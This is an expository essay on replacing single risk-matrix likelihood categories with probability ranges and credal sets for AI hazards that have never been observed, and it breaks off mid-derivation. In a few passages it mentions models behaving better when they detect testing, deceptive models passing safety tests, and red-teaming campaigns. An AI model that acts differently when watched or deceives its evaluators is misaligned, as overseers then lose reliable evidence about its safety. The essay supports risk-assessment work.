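# Imprecise Probabilities and Ranges as Alternatives to a Single Risk-Matrix Likelihood Category for Novel AI Hazards

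## The problem of one likelihood category for a hazard never observed

A risk matrix is a grid for rating hazards. One axis lists categories of severity, from trivial to catastrophic, and the other lists categories of likelihood, each covering a range of probabilities such as 1% to 5%. An assessor picks one category on each axis for a hazard, and the cell where they meet gives the rating. Companies, armed forces and governments have used risk matrices for decades, and people who assess artificial intelligence (AI) systems have begun to use them too.

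A risk matrix assigns each hazard exactly one likelihood category. For a harm that no AI system has yet caused, the evidence may fit several categories about equally well, but the assessor still has to pick one. Some alternatives show this spread. Imprecise probability methods let the assessor state an interval of probability or a set of probability distributions. Another approach scores the evidence for a hazard separately from the evidence against it and treats the remainder as ignorance. These methods are mathematically rigorous, but it is much less clear whether they lead anyone to act differently.

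### How a matrix turns judgements into a rating

*Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (Krisper, 2021) reproduces the matrix in US Military Standard 882C, which has four severity categories (catastrophic, critical, marginal, negligible) and five likelihood categories (frequent, probable, occasional, remote, improbable). A critical hazard falls in a "medium" cell if the assessor judges it to be remote and in a "high" cell if the assessor judges it to be occasional. The organisation then acts on the rating, typically by reducing high risks and tolerating low ones.

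The UK Ministry of Defence says in its guidance *Safety Risk Matrices* that non-specialists readily understand risk matrices, and that one chart can cover harm to people, harm to the environment and financial loss. It also warns that matrices are good for comparing issues within one system but poor at showing absolute risk. However, in the two online experiments of *How People Understand Risk Matrices*, with 2,699 participants in total, people did not always understand matrices better than plain text.

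Several proposals and policies for AI have the same form. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) offers a grid for multi-modal AI models that closely follows the military one, in which a critical hazard of occasional frequency receives the code 2C. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes an AI developer that multiplies likelihood, severity and observability into a single score between 1 and 64. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI accepts a matrix as one of several formats for risk estimates. In *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) cite one of the Code's examples, which pairs "probability: unlikely" with "impact: high".

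### Chance variation and lack of knowledge

Aleatoric uncertainty comes from chance variation, and epistemic uncertainty comes from lack of knowledge. *Aleatory and epistemic uncertainty in reliability analysis* (Li, Valdebenito and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the difference with wind on a building. The wind varies by chance. Engineers estimate its long-run strength from historical records, so their estimates also have epistemic uncertainty, which shrinks as the records grow.

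A likelihood category can describe chance well. If a river's records show a damaging flood in three years out of every hundred, "1% to 5% a year" is a fair summary. But an assessor who knows almost nothing about a hazard may also write "1% to 5%" as a cautious middle choice, and readers of the matrix can't tell the two entries apart.

*Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) disputes a definition often used in machine learning, that epistemic uncertainty is the part that more data will remove. It gives a case in which no amount of data from the deployed system would help, although a single observation from elsewhere would settle the matter. AI hazards that depend on a future capability seem similar. A developer learns little about a successor with new capabilities by watching another million uneventful conversations with today's model.

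RAND's *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty* defines deep uncertainty as a condition in which experts or stakeholders do not know, or cannot agree on, the models that describe how a system works, the probability distributions for its key variables, or the value to place on different outcomes. Disagreement about models and distributions directly affects the likelihood axis of a risk matrix, because without an agreed model analysts cannot calculate which category to choose.

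### Why there is no frequency to read off

Estimating a frequency requires a count of events and a count of the occasions on which the event could have happened. Cyber intrusions are common enough to provide both, so Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, considers the usual tools of probability often appropriate for them. For a hazard that depends on a capability no model has shown, both counts are zero, because the systems that could cause the harm do not exist yet. Years of safe operation by weaker models do not add to the count of occasions. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, describe the uncertainty about advanced AI as largely epistemic and attribute it to missing historical data, outsiders' limited access to the models, and training procedures whose products even the developers find hard to interpret.

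Nuclear engineers faced a version of this problem. The US Reactor Safety Study of 1975 estimated the probability of a catastrophic reactor accident by breaking the accident down into smaller failures, assigning each a probability and combining them through a logical tree. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, take inspiration from that study but explain why its method does not carry over to AI unchanged. The method assumes that engineers can list the ways a system may fail before it fails. Large language models work in open-ended settings, their decision logic is opaque, and their errors can be hard to spot. Gains in capability can also shift the probabilities suddenly, so an estimate for one model may be badly wrong for the next.

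Laboratory tests only partly make up for the lack of observed events. Lohn mentions an analysis in which AI models advocated the use of tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of simulations. That is a frequency, but converting it into the likelihood of a nuclear strike requires knowing how real crises unfold and how far leaders would defer to a machine's advice. Expert judgement is the usual fallback, but Jackson and colleagues warn that experts struggle to give informed judgements without data to calibrate on. The results reflect this difficulty. Lohn cites two groups whose estimates for an AI-caused existential catastrophe differed by a factor of 250.

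### Ambiguous inputs

Cox (2008), in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, showed mathematically that a typical risk matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small share of randomly chosen pairs of hazards (for example, less than 10%), a flaw Cox called poor resolution. A matrix can also give identical ratings to hazards of very different size, a related flaw called range compression. If a likelihood category runs from 5% to 25%, one event in it can be almost five times as likely as another.

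The ranking can even be backwards. Krisper retells an example from Cox in which one machine spills an ounce of fuel five times an hour and another spills ten pounds once a week. Under Standard 882C, both spills arguably count as frequent, but the ounce counts as negligible and the ten pounds as marginal or critical. The second machine therefore gets the higher rating, even though the first spills 52.5 pounds a week.

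For a novel hazard, the most serious of Cox's complaints is that the inputs are ambiguous. Users have to interpret the categories, and different users may give the same risk opposite ratings. Part of the problem is the wording of the scales. Krisper's example is ISO 26262, an international safety standard for cars, which has an "exposure" scale for how much of a car's life involves a given situation. Assessors may measure exposure by how often the situation arises or by how long it lasts, and switching between the two can change the score entirely. The choice can also greatly affect development costs, which Krisper says fall by half with a single step down from the standard's top safety level.

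The definition of the event matters just as much. *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (2026) points out that the same AI harm can look improbable per interaction but probable per year. Suppose each conversation with a chatbot carries a one-in-ten-million chance of some serious harm, independently of the others. That chance would fall in a matrix's lowest likelihood category. Over a million conversations, the chance of at least one such harm is about 9.5%.

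Careful drafting resolves such ambiguities by fixing the event, the population and the period, so that assessors are at least rating the same thing. It does not help when the event is clear but the evidence does not settle its probability. Krisper writes that uncertainty large enough to span several classes "cannot be encoded". The reader of the matrix sees the width of the chosen category and may mistake it for the width of the assessor's uncertainty.

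Cox advised using risk matrices cautiously and explaining the judgements behind them. Krisper would replace them with fully quantitative methods, in which the assessor enters a value, a range or a probability distribution for each factor and a computer simulates the result. These methods suit a hazard for which someone can defend a distribution, but under deep uncertainty people cannot agree on one.

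### An invented example

Every figure in the following example is an invention, chosen to keep the sums easy. A company plans to release an AI model. One specified harm, which no model has ever caused, would cost $1,000 million if it occurred. A safeguard would remove the hazard completely and costs $20 million. If the company simply weighs money against money, it should buy the safeguard whenever the probability of the harm, multiplied by $1,000 million, exceeds $20 million. The two sides balance at

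20 ÷ 1,000 = 2%.

This figure is the break-even probability, the cost of the safeguard divided by the loss it prevents.

The company's evidence supports any probability from 0.1% to 10%. The expected loss is therefore between $1 million and $100 million, and the safeguard costs $20 million. The company's matrix has five likelihood categories, with the same bands as the UK government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026).

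| Likelihood category | Expected loss across the band | Is the $20 million safeguard worth buying? | Does the evidence reach this band? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.2% | Under $2 million | No | Yes |
| 0.2% to 1% | $2 million to $10 million | No | Yes |
| 1% to 5% | $10 million to $50 million | Only above 2% | Yes |
| 5% to 25% | $50 million to $250 million | Yes | Yes, up to 10% |
| Above 25% | Over $250 million | Yes | No |

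The range overlaps four of the five bands, but the assessor may enter only one. Entering either of the two lowest bands in effect rejects the safeguard, and entering 5% to 25% in effect approves its purchase. The 1% to 5% band contains the break-even probability, so it leaves the decision open, although a company that uses the band's midpoint, 3%, would buy the safeguard.

Taking the middle of the range doesn't settle the decision, because the answer depends on which average the company uses. The ordinary average of 0.1% and 10% is 5.05%, which falls in the 5% to 25% band and favours the safeguard. The geometric mean is 1%, which is on the border between two bands, and at that likelihood the company should keep its $20 million. The geometric mean is arguably the more natural middle on a scale whose inner bands each span a factor of five, but either average would be easy to defend.

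The finished matrix shows none of this. Suppose the assessor chose the 0.2% to 1% category. A manager who looks at the matrix sees an unlikely hazard, has no reason to suspect that the evidence was consistent with probabilities up to 10%, and may never hear of the safeguard. The assessor has made a $20 million spending decision, quite possibly without calculating the break-even probability.

The problem in this example remains even if the company uses the matrix only to choose which hazards to analyse properly, because that step removes the kind of hazard that the assessor has put in one of the low likelihood bands. Defenders of matrices could fairly say that this is good practice, and that no sensible company would decide such a purchase with a matrix.

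### Does a range change the decision?

Suppose the assessor reports "0.1% to 10%" instead of choosing a band. On one view, this changes what the company does. The manager can see that the 2% threshold lies inside the range, so the evidence does not settle whether to buy the safeguard. She might pay for tests that could narrow the range, buy the safeguard as a precaution, or hold back the release. In each case, the person responsible for the budget makes the decision, which the assessor had previously made by accident.

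The opposing view is that a range shows how uncertain the likelihood is but doesn't help anyone decide. The company must still choose whether to buy the safeguard, and a range of 0.1% to 10% is compatible with either choice. Someone will have to pick a point inside the range, or adopt a rule that amounts to picking one. The decision may well be the same as with a single category, although the record would show the uncertainty more honestly. If this view is right, people given ranges should decide much as people given a single category do, whereas the first view implies that their decisions should differ in ways that can be traced to the range.

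## Lower and upper probabilities and credal sets

In the invented example, the assessor reports a probability of "0.1% to 10%" for the harm. In imprecise probability, the lower probability, 0.1%, is the smallest value that the evidence allows, and the upper probability, 10%, is the largest. The manager could misread the range as a best guess of about 5% with a margin of error, or as a claim that every value between the ends is equally likely.

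### Definitions

A probability distribution assigns a probability to every possible outcome, and the probabilities add up to 100%. The example has only two outcomes, harm and no harm, so one number, the probability of harm, fixes the whole distribution. The credal set is the set of all distributions compatible with the evidence or with the assessor's beliefs. Here it contains every distribution that gives the harm a probability between 0.1% and 10%. For a credal set C and an event E, Wheeler, in *A Gentle Approach to Imprecise Probability*, defines the two bounds in a way that comes to this:

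lower P(E) = the minimum of p(E) over all distributions p in C

upper P(E) = the maximum of p(E) over all distributions p in C

Each bound also determines a bound on the opposite event, because upper P(E) = 1 − lower P(not E). Since the harm has an upper probability of 10%, "no harm" has a lower probability of 90%. If an assessor knows a probability exactly, the credal set has one member and the two bounds are equal, while an assessor who knows nothing has bounds of 0% and 100%.

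Each distribution in the set also gives an expected loss, and the smallest and largest of these are the lower and upper expected loss. For a single harm, they are the lower and upper probability multiplied by the cost of the harm, which gives $1 million and $100 million, as before. With the safeguard, both bounds are $20 million. If the cost of the harm could also be anywhere from $500 million to $2,000 million, the expected loss without the safeguard would run from $0.5 million to $200 million. In either case, the price of the safeguard falls inside the range, so the company needs a decision rule for choosing when the probability is a range.

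### Levi and Walley

The philosopher Isaac Levi and the statistician Peter Walley did most to turn these ideas into a theory. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Historical appendix* describes their predecessors. John Maynard Keynes argued in 1921 that some probabilities have no numerical value, and I.J. Good held that most subjective probabilities can be specified only to within an interval.

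Levi, writing from the 1970s onwards, argued that an assessor may refuse to name a number out of "a very clear and cool judgement" that the evidence does not warrant one. He saw a credal set as a record of unresolved conflict, like the opinions of a divided committee. He required the set to be convex, meaning that if it contains two distributions, it must contain every weighted average of them, because each average is a possible way to settle the conflict.

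A convex credal set can, awkwardly, include distributions in which failures are dependent even when every expert believes they are independent. Suppose one expert gives each of two safeguards a one-third chance of failing, another gives each a two-thirds chance, and both think the failures are independent. A convex set containing both experts' distributions must also contain their average, which gives each safeguard a one-half chance of failing. If the failures were independent under this average, the chance of both failing would be 1/4, but it is 5/18.

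Walley's 1991 book *Statistical Reasoning with Imprecise Probabilities* did much to popularize the field's name, and it bases its theory on betting. Bruno de Finetti had defined a person's probability for an event as the price at which that person would either buy or sell a contract that pays one unit if the event happens. In 1961 C.A.B. Smith let the buying and selling prices differ, and Walley built on this. In *Measures of uncertainty in expert systems*, Walley (1996) calls the demand for a single price the "dogma of precision".

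Someone whose probabilities for the AI harm run from 0.1% to 10% would pay up to $1 million for a contract that pays $1 billion if the harm occurs, and would sell it for $100 million or more. At prices in between, the theory does not commit her to buying or selling. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Formal appendix* states the theorem that connects these prices to Levi's sets: a person's buying prices for bets on events are coherent exactly when they are the lowest expected values of those bets over some set of probability distributions.

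Walley argued against interpreting the bounds as limits on one exact but unknown probability, because in most problems that exact probability has no useful meaning. This seems right for a harm that depends on an AI system nobody has built, since no long-run frequency exists for the bounds to contain.

### Confidence intervals and distributions over probabilities

A confidence interval looks like a probability interval but is calculated from a sample. A statistician with a century of flood records can calculate a 95% confidence interval for the yearly frequency of floods. The 95% means that if the statistician repeated the method on many such samples, about 95% of the resulting intervals would contain the true frequency. The range of 0.1% to 10% has no such percentage, and an assessor can state such a range without a sample. An assessor who has a sample may use the ends of a confidence interval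 as lower and upper probabilities, but this assumes that the particular interval contains the true frequency.

A distribution over probabilities assigns weights to the values inside the range. It might make 1% the most credible value, for example, and 9% fairly implausible. A probability interval has no weights, so a manager who assumes that the true value is probably near the middle is adding an assumption that the interval doesn't include.

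The width of a range also does not reliably show how much evidence the assessor had. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) describes two equally reliable witnesses, one of whom says that a coin favours heads and the other that it favours tails. The range for heads should be wide because the evidence conflicts, not because it is missing. Likewise, an AI developer with two thorough but contradictory sets of test results might report the same range as a developer with no results.

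New evidence changes every distribution in the set. By Bayes' rule, the odds of the harm after a test equal the odds before it multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the test result if the harm will occur divided by its probability if the harm will not. If a reassuring result has a likelihood ratio of one tenth, the range of 0.1% to 10% becomes roughly 0.01% to 1.1%. This is below the break-even probability of 2%, so the company can keep its $20 million. An alarming result with a ratio of five gives a range of about 0.5% to 36%, which still includes 2% and so does not settle the decision.

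A range of 0% to 100%, which represents total ignorance, stays the same after any ordinary test result, because no finite likelihood ratio can move a probability of exactly 0 or exactly 1. Philosophers call this belief inertia. Walley responded that starting with no assumptions should yield no conclusions, and that evidence can still change a set that assumes only slightly more. An assessor therefore has to rule out some probabilities before test results can change the range.

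### Why a set holds more than separate intervals

Suppose two harms can happen only if thieves steal the company's model, and the assessor puts the probability of a theft at 1% to 50%. After a theft, hazard 1 would follow with probability 20% and hazard 2 with probability 10%. The overall ranges are

hazard 1: 0.2% to 10%

hazard 2: 0.1% to 5%

Hazard 1 is twice as likely as hazard 2 in every distribution of the credal set, because both probabilities depend on the same unknown chance of theft. If the two harms are equally severe and the company can prevent only one, it should prevent hazard 1. A manager who saw only the intervals could conclude that the hazards can't be ranked, because the intervals overlap for most of their length and are consistent with a probability of 0.2% for hazard 1 and 5% for hazard 2.

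Replacing the set with separate intervals loses information about the difference between the two probabilities. The intervals alone allow hazard 1 minus hazard 2 to be anywhere from −4.8 to +9.9 percentage points, while the set limits it to between +0.1 and +5 points, so hazard 1 is more probable than hazard 2 throughout the set.

The same thing happens with a single hazard and two options. If a free measure halves the probability of the original $1,000 million harm, the expected loss is $1 million to $100 million without the measure and $0.5 million to $50 million with it. These ranges overlap too, but the company should adopt the measure because it halves the expected loss whatever the probability is.

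Wheeler shows that even a complete list of lower and upper probabilities may not identify the credal set they came from. In his example, a tossed soup can may land upright, on its side or upside down. He constructs two credal sets that both give 15% to 50% for upright, 25% to 60% for the side and 15% to 50% for upside down. In one set, the probability of "side" exceeds that of "upside down" by at most 45 percentage points, and in the other by at most 35. A bet that wins a euro on "side" and loses one on "upside down" would therefore have different upper expected values under the two sets. Wheeler lists "E is twice as probable as F" among the judgements that lower probabilities of events cannot express.

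### Carrying ranges through several steps

Assessors often break a novel harm into steps, because they may have something to say about each step although nobody has seen the whole sequence. Suppose a harm occurs if an AI model has a dangerous capability and a determined group tries to exploit it. The assessor puts the capability at 10% to 50% and, given the capability, puts an attempt at 1% to 20%. The probability of both is the product of the two, so

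lowest: 10% × 1% = 0.1%

highest: 50% × 20% = 10%

which is the range in the running example. The calculation allows any value for the capability to go with any value for the attempt. If the evidence showed that the two high values could not be true together, the credal set would leave out that combination and the range would shrink.

Uncertainty builds up quickly in such chains. The first range spans a factor of 5 and the second a factor of 20, so their product spans a factor of 100. A third range spanning a factor of 10 would widen this to 1,000. An assessor who multiplied only the midpoints, 30% and 10.5%, would get 3.15%, with no indication of that spread.

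Multiplying is correct only if the second range is conditional on the first step. Suppose that 1% to 20% is instead the probability that the group makes an attempt at all, whether or not the model has the capability. Then the answer depends on how the two events are connected. For events A and B with known probabilities, the Fréchet bounds, which take their name from the mathematician Maurice Fréchet, are

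max(0, p(A) + p(B) − 1) ≤ p(A and B) ≤ min(p(A), p(B))

The upper bound holds because two events cannot happen together more often than the rarer one happens. The lower bound is above zero only when the two probabilities add up to more than 100%, which forces the events to overlap. In the example, the joint probability can be as high as 20% if the group makes attempts only when the capability exists, and as low as 0% if it makes them only when the capability is absent. Assuming independence would bring back the range of 0.1% to 10% and cut the upper expected loss from $200 million to $100 million, but there is no evidence for that assumption.

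Even when the probability of each event is known exactly, the probability that they occur together can be imprecise. In Walley's example, two events each have a probability of exactly one half, with no judgement about how they depend on each other, so the probability of both is anywhere from 0 to one half. The same problem affects layered safeguards. If a filter and a human reviewer each miss 1% of dangerous outputs, multiplying the two rates suggests that 0.01% get past both, but if they miss the same outputs, the figure is 1%.

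Chains of conditional statements can fail more badly. Walley discusses a case in which B is certain given A, and C is at least 99.9% probable given B. These two judgements allow C to have any probability from 0% to 100% given A, because A might lie entirely within the 0.1% of exceptions. For example, suppose that every deceptive model passes a certain safety test, and that 99.9% of the models that pass are harmless. It doesn't follow that a deceptive model is probably harmless. The assessor needs a further judgement to narrow the range. If at least 1% of the models that pass were deceptive, at least 90% of the deceptive ones would have to be harmless.

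### Is one distribution enough?

Many statisticians think lower and upper probabilities and credal sets are unnecessary. Dennis Lindley, a leading defender of Bayesian statistics, proposed measuring all uncertainty against an urn. An event has a probability of 2% for you if you find it exactly as uncertain as drawing a red ball at random from an urn in which 2 of the 100 balls are red. These numbers add and multiply as proportions do, so they obey the rules of probability.

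Lindley (2000), in *The Philosophy of Statistics*, accepts that people may struggle to find the right number, but compares it to the distance to the moon, which exists even for someone who has no idea how to measure it. In *The Probability Approach to the Treatment of Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence*, Lindley (1987) had issued the challenge that probability can do better than alternative methods at anything they can do. O'Hagan and Oakley (2004) likewise call probability the only logical way to represent uncertainty and say the imprecision lies in what experts manage to state. Lindley still thought the matter was open to argument, and he called Walley's book "a fine critique".

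A follower of Lindley would deal with the range of 0.1% to 10% by putting a distribution over it. Let p be the unknown probability of the harm, and let F be the assessor's distribution for p. Flage, Aven and colleagues, in *Concerns, challenges and directions of development for the issue of representing uncertainty*, give the standard result that the probability of the harm is the integral of p with respect to F, which is the mean of p. The expected loss is that mean times $1,000 million. Only the mean matters for a single choice about whether to buy the safeguard, so two assessors with the same mean should decide alike, even if one has a much wider distribution. The spread matters if the company can run tests first, because new evidence usually shifts a wide distribution more.

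The mean depends on the shape of the distribution, which the evidence in the example doesn't determine. The table shows three ways of spreading the weight "evenly" over the same range.

| What the assessor treats as evenly spread | Mean | Median | Expected loss | Buy the $20 million safeguard? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The probability, from 0.1% to 10% (uniform) | 5.05% | 5.05% | $50.5 million | Yes |
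| The logarithm of the probability (log-uniform) | 2.15% | 1% | $21.5 million | Yes, narrowly |
| The number N in "one chance in N", from 10 to 1,000 | 0.47% | 0.20% | $4.7 million | No |

A log-uniform distribution gives the range from 0.1% to 1% the same weight as the range from 1% to 10%. Its mean is (10% − 0.1%) ÷ ln(100), or 2.15%. About 65% of its weight lies below the break-even probability of 2%, but the high values raise the mean just above it. If the assessor lowers the bottom of the range from 0.1% to 0.01%, the mean drops to about 1.45% and the company should no longer buy. It would be odd for a $20 million purchase to depend on whether the most optimistic estimate is one in a thousand or one in ten thousand.

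The last row of the table applies a more general argument, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy takes from Jake Chandler. A person who suspends judgement about a quantity should also suspend judgement about its reciprocal, since the two describe the same thing. Climate scientists, for instance, can describe a cloud by how fast its ice falls or by how long the ice stays up. A distribution that is flat over one is not flat over the other, so no single distribution expresses ignorance of both, but the set of all distributions does.

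Lindley's side can answer that the assessor should derive the shape from her beliefs rather than pick a flat one for convenience. That is reasonable if her beliefs are detailed enough to determine a shape, but Oakley and O'Hagan (2007) themselves point out that experts usually make too few statements to identify a unique distribution. Analysts then fit a convenient family of curves, which forces the expert's beliefs into that family and ignores the many other distributions that would fit her statements. One could assign probabilities to all the candidate distributions, but for the purchase, averaging over them would again give one number, which would depend on those probabilities.

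Supporters of ranges face a similar complaint. Flage and colleagues observe that an assessor who finds one number arbitrary must now choose two, and that many assessors struggle to see what they have gained. Walley denied that two bounds require twice the precision. One can place Aristotle's life between 400 and 300 BC without knowing his dates. This answer works well when the bounds are wide and easy to defend, but less well when the decision depends on exactly where a bound falls. In the example, an upper probability of 1.9% would rule out the safeguard, while one of 2.1% would leave the decision open.

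Lindley's side also has the stronger argument on one practical point. In Walley's theory, a person can decline to buy or sell a bet at prices inside her range, but the company does not have that option. Walley accepted that imprecise judgements may leave more than one reasonable course of action.

Flage and colleagues argue that the case for a single distribution depends on who makes the decision. If the assessor is also the decision-maker, they consider it arguable that her own subjective probability is all she needs. Usually, though, analysts produce the assessment and someone else acts on it. That person cannot tell whether a figure rests on abundant data and well-tested models or on strong assumptions and guesswork. In the example, a manager who receives only "2.15%" cannot see that a distribution with another shape would have reversed the advice.

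They recommend a compromise. When background knowledge is poor and unstructured, they would still have analysts give exact probabilities and explicitly describe the knowledge and assumptions behind them. They would add intervals only where the available information supports particular bounds. For example, an expert might say that the probability of one outcome is at most 20%, and that there is no evidence for or against another. The analyst could record these judgements directly as 0% to 20% and 0% to 100%, without inventing more precise values.

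## Setting the bounds when there are no incidents to count

An assessor who reports "0.1% to 10%" for a harm that has never happened has to justify both ends of the range. The usual evidence is a run of clean tests, a written argument that the system is safe, or the judgement of experts. All of these constrain the upper end more than the lower one. Clean tests, however many, can't show that the harm has at least some minimum chance of happening.

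### Tests with no failures

If a developer runs n independent trials without a failure, dividing failures by trials gives a rate of zero, whether n is 10 or 10 million. Bayesian methods avoid this by starting from a prior, a probability distribution that the assessor chooses before seeing any results. When there are few results, though, the prior largely determines the answer. According to *Interval Estimation for Conditional Failure Rates of Transmission Lines with Limited Samples* (2016), a single prior with no observations returns the proportions that the analyst put into it.

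Walley's imprecise Dirichlet model uses a set of priors instead. For trials that either fail or succeed, each prior acts like a batch of s imaginary trials, of which a fraction t failed. After k failures in n real trials, the estimated chance that the next trial fails is

(k + s × t) ÷ (n + s)

The model fixes s but lets t be anything between 0 and 1. With no failures, the lower probability is 0 and the upper probability is

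s ÷ (n + s)

Walley introduced the model in 1996 and suggested an s of 1 or 2, according to *Direct Nonparametric Predictive Inference Classification Trees* (2021). The table gives the upper probability for three values of s, next to the conventional 95% confidence bound.

| Clean trials | Upper probability, s = 1 | Upper probability, s = 2 | Upper probability, s = 10 | 95% confidence bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
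| 0 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 100 | 0.99% | 1.96% | 9.1% | 2.95% |
| 520 | 0.19% | 0.38% | 1.9% | 0.57% |
| 1,000 | 0.10% | 0.20% | 0.99% | 0.30% |

The confidence bound is the highest failure rate that would still give a 5% chance of seeing no failures. If the rate is p, the chance of no failures in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when p is about 3 ÷ n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies it to red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke a model into harmful output. Zero harmful outputs from 520 prompts gives a bound of 0.57%, and zero from 2,100 gives 0.14%.

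The model's upper probability is the chance that the next trial fails under the least favourable prior in the set, and it has no confidence level, whereas the confidence bound limits the long-run failure rate. An analyst can calculate a 95% limit on the failure rate from the least favourable prior. With s = 1, this limit is exactly the rule of three's bound, and with s = 2 it is higher, at about 4.7 ÷ n.

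The choice of s matters most when there are no failures, which is the usual situation for a novel hazard. *A robust Bayesian approach to modelling epistemic uncertainty in common-cause failure models* (2013), a study of faults that disable several nuclear safety components at once, concludes that s = 2 makes the model learn too fast from zero counts and that a larger value seems mandatory. If a company needs an upper probability of 2%, it needs 98 failure-free trials with s = 2 and 490 with s = 10, and the trials don't indicate which s is right.

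Some other bounds are much looser. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) proposes that regulators certify an AI system using an upper bound on its failure probability from Hoeffding's inequality, a general result about averages. The inequality does not use the fact that results vary little when every trial is clean. After 1,000 clean trials it gives a 95% bound of about 3.9%, roughly 13 times the rule of three's, and reaching 0.3% would take some 166,000 trials. The paper acknowledges that developers might therefore retrain or abandon models that are safe enough.

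Researchers have begun to use sets of priors for language models. *More Agents, More Reliable?* (2026) estimates the failure probability of AI agents under 32 different settings of the prior and reports the range of the resulting averages. It warns that this range shows only how much the estimate depends on the choice of prior, not the sampling uncertainty from running a limited number of tests. A reader who mistook it for a 95% interval would think the failure probability was known more precisely than it is.

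### Belief inertia

The imprecise Dirichlet model starts at 0% to 100% and then narrows, which seems to contradict the previous section's result that a completely open range never moves. That result, belief inertia, applies to a hypothesis that is simply true or false, such as "this model has a dangerous capability". Suppose a test comes back clean 10% of the time if the hypothesis is true and 90% of the time if it is false. If the assessor's prior probability is q, the probability after a clean test is

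0.1q ÷ (0.9 − 0.8q)

Evidence that lowers a prior of 50% to 10% lowers a prior of 90% only to 50% and a prior of 99.9% only to about 99.1%. An assessor who allows every prior, however close to 100%, therefore still allows every final probability.

The imprecise Dirichlet model's range can narrow with testing because the model fixes s, which sets how much evidence it takes to shift the priors. With s at one million, 1,000 clean trials would lower the upper probability only to 99.9%. If the set contained priors with every value of s, the range would stay at 0% to 100% however many clean trials were run. Fixing s at 2 excludes the priors that need a lot of evidence to shift, so the model makes an assumption before testing begins, even though its range starts at 0% to 100%.

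The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy surveys several replies to belief inertia. Susanna Rinard argues that a fully open range is never a legitimate state of belief, so nobody should start from one. Another reply changes the rule for learning, so that the assessor discards any prior that made the observed evidence extremely improbable. The encyclopedia says this idea needs more work, but a simple version gives the same result as the rule of three. If an assessor starts with every possible failure rate and discards those that gave the clean run less than a 5% chance, the remaining rates run from 0 to about 3 ÷ n. The 5% cut-off is a convention, and a 1% cut-off would leave rates up to about 4.6 ÷ n.

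Elkin (2017), in *Imprecise Probability in Epistemology*, defends imprecise probability as a model of complete ignorance but concedes that it has shortcomings as an account of learning from evidence. That seems fair, because a completely open range accurately describes knowing nothing, but something other than the tests has to narrow it first.

### From clean tests to deployment

The company in the running example cares whether the harm happens at all, and its break-even probability is 2%, so it needs to convert the bound on the failure rate per test into a bound on the probability of at least one harm. If the model will hold a million conversations, an upper probability of 0.2% per conversation means the harm could still be practically certain. To lower the upper probability of at least one harm to 2%, with s = 2, the developer would need close to 100 million clean test conversations.

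Even that calculation assumes the tests resemble real use. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025) builds this assumption into its definition of reliability, the probability that a model will complete its next n tasks without failure under a stated pattern of use. Kaur compared two public sets of red-teaming prompts with 9,089 real user queries and found that the test prompts resembled one another more than three times as closely as they resembled the queries. The difference doesn't make them bad tests, because they imitate attackers and the queries came from ordinary users. But a harm that occurs only on inputs the tests rarely include could be common in deployment and never appear in testing.

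Test prompts are also often not independent, because testers write many variations on one template. With families of 25 prompts and a modest correlation of 0.1 within each family, Kaur's correction reduces 520 prompts to the equivalent of about 150. As a rough guide, that raises the 95% upper bound from 0.57% to about 2%. A model may also behave better when it detects that it is being tested, in which case even a very large sample with no incidents is weak evidence of how it behaves elsewhere.

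*Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025) cites an earlier result that, after a developer fixes a fault, it is more conservative to keep the failure and the previous successes on the record and assume the fix changed nothing than to start counting clean tests again from zero.

Better tests can do more than additional ones. Kaur judges a test by how much its results differ between dangerous and safe models. In one of Kaur's examples, a skilled red-teaming campaign elicits harm from 90% of dangerous models and 10% of acceptable ones, so a failed campaign divides the odds of danger by nine. The previous section split the running example's harm into a capability, with a probability of 10% to 50%, and an attempt to exploit it, with a probability of 1% to 20%. One failed campaign would cut the first range to between 1.2% and 10%. The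 probability of harm would then range from 0.012% to 2%, and its upper end would equal the break-even probability. A second, fully independent failed campaign would lower the upper end to about 0.24%, and the company could keep its $20 million.

If the campaign also succeeded against 85% of acceptable models, a single failure would reduce the upper end only from 10% to 8%. Developers can't know which case they are in unless they try the procedure on a model known to have the capability. Laboratories routinely build such models, according to Kaur, but almost none publish the success rate.

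Among test results, only a successful campaign can raise the lower end of the range. If testers reliably reproduce the dangerous behaviour, the capability is close to certain, and the only uncertainty left is whether someone will attempt the harm. The probability range for the harm then becomes roughly 1% to 20%.

### Doubt about the safety argument

Many developers rely on a safety case, which is a structured, evidence-backed argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Its conclusion might be that the probability of failure is below some figure, but the argument could be wrong. Conservative Bayesian inference is a method for including that doubt in the bound.

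*Towards a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) was partly a response to the licensing of Sizewell B, a British nuclear reactor, in the early 1990s. The reactor's software protection system was originally required to fail on no more than 1 in 10,000 demands, meaning occasions when it has to act. Experts could not agree that the evidence supported this figure. A review then found that 1 in 1,000 would be enough, partly because a simpler backup system could provide more of the protection, and the regulators accepted the software on that basis. At one stage the reasoning seemed to be that people who were reasonably confident the system met the 1 in 10,000 requirement could be certain it met the 1 in 1,000 one.

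Bishop and colleagues asked when such reasoning is valid. Suppose an expert has confidence 1 − x that the failure probability is at most y, and will say nothing more. The most pessimistic distribution that fits this statement puts all the confidence at y itself and all the doubt at certain failure. The chance of failure on the next demand is then at most

(1 − x) × y + x × 1 = x + y − xy

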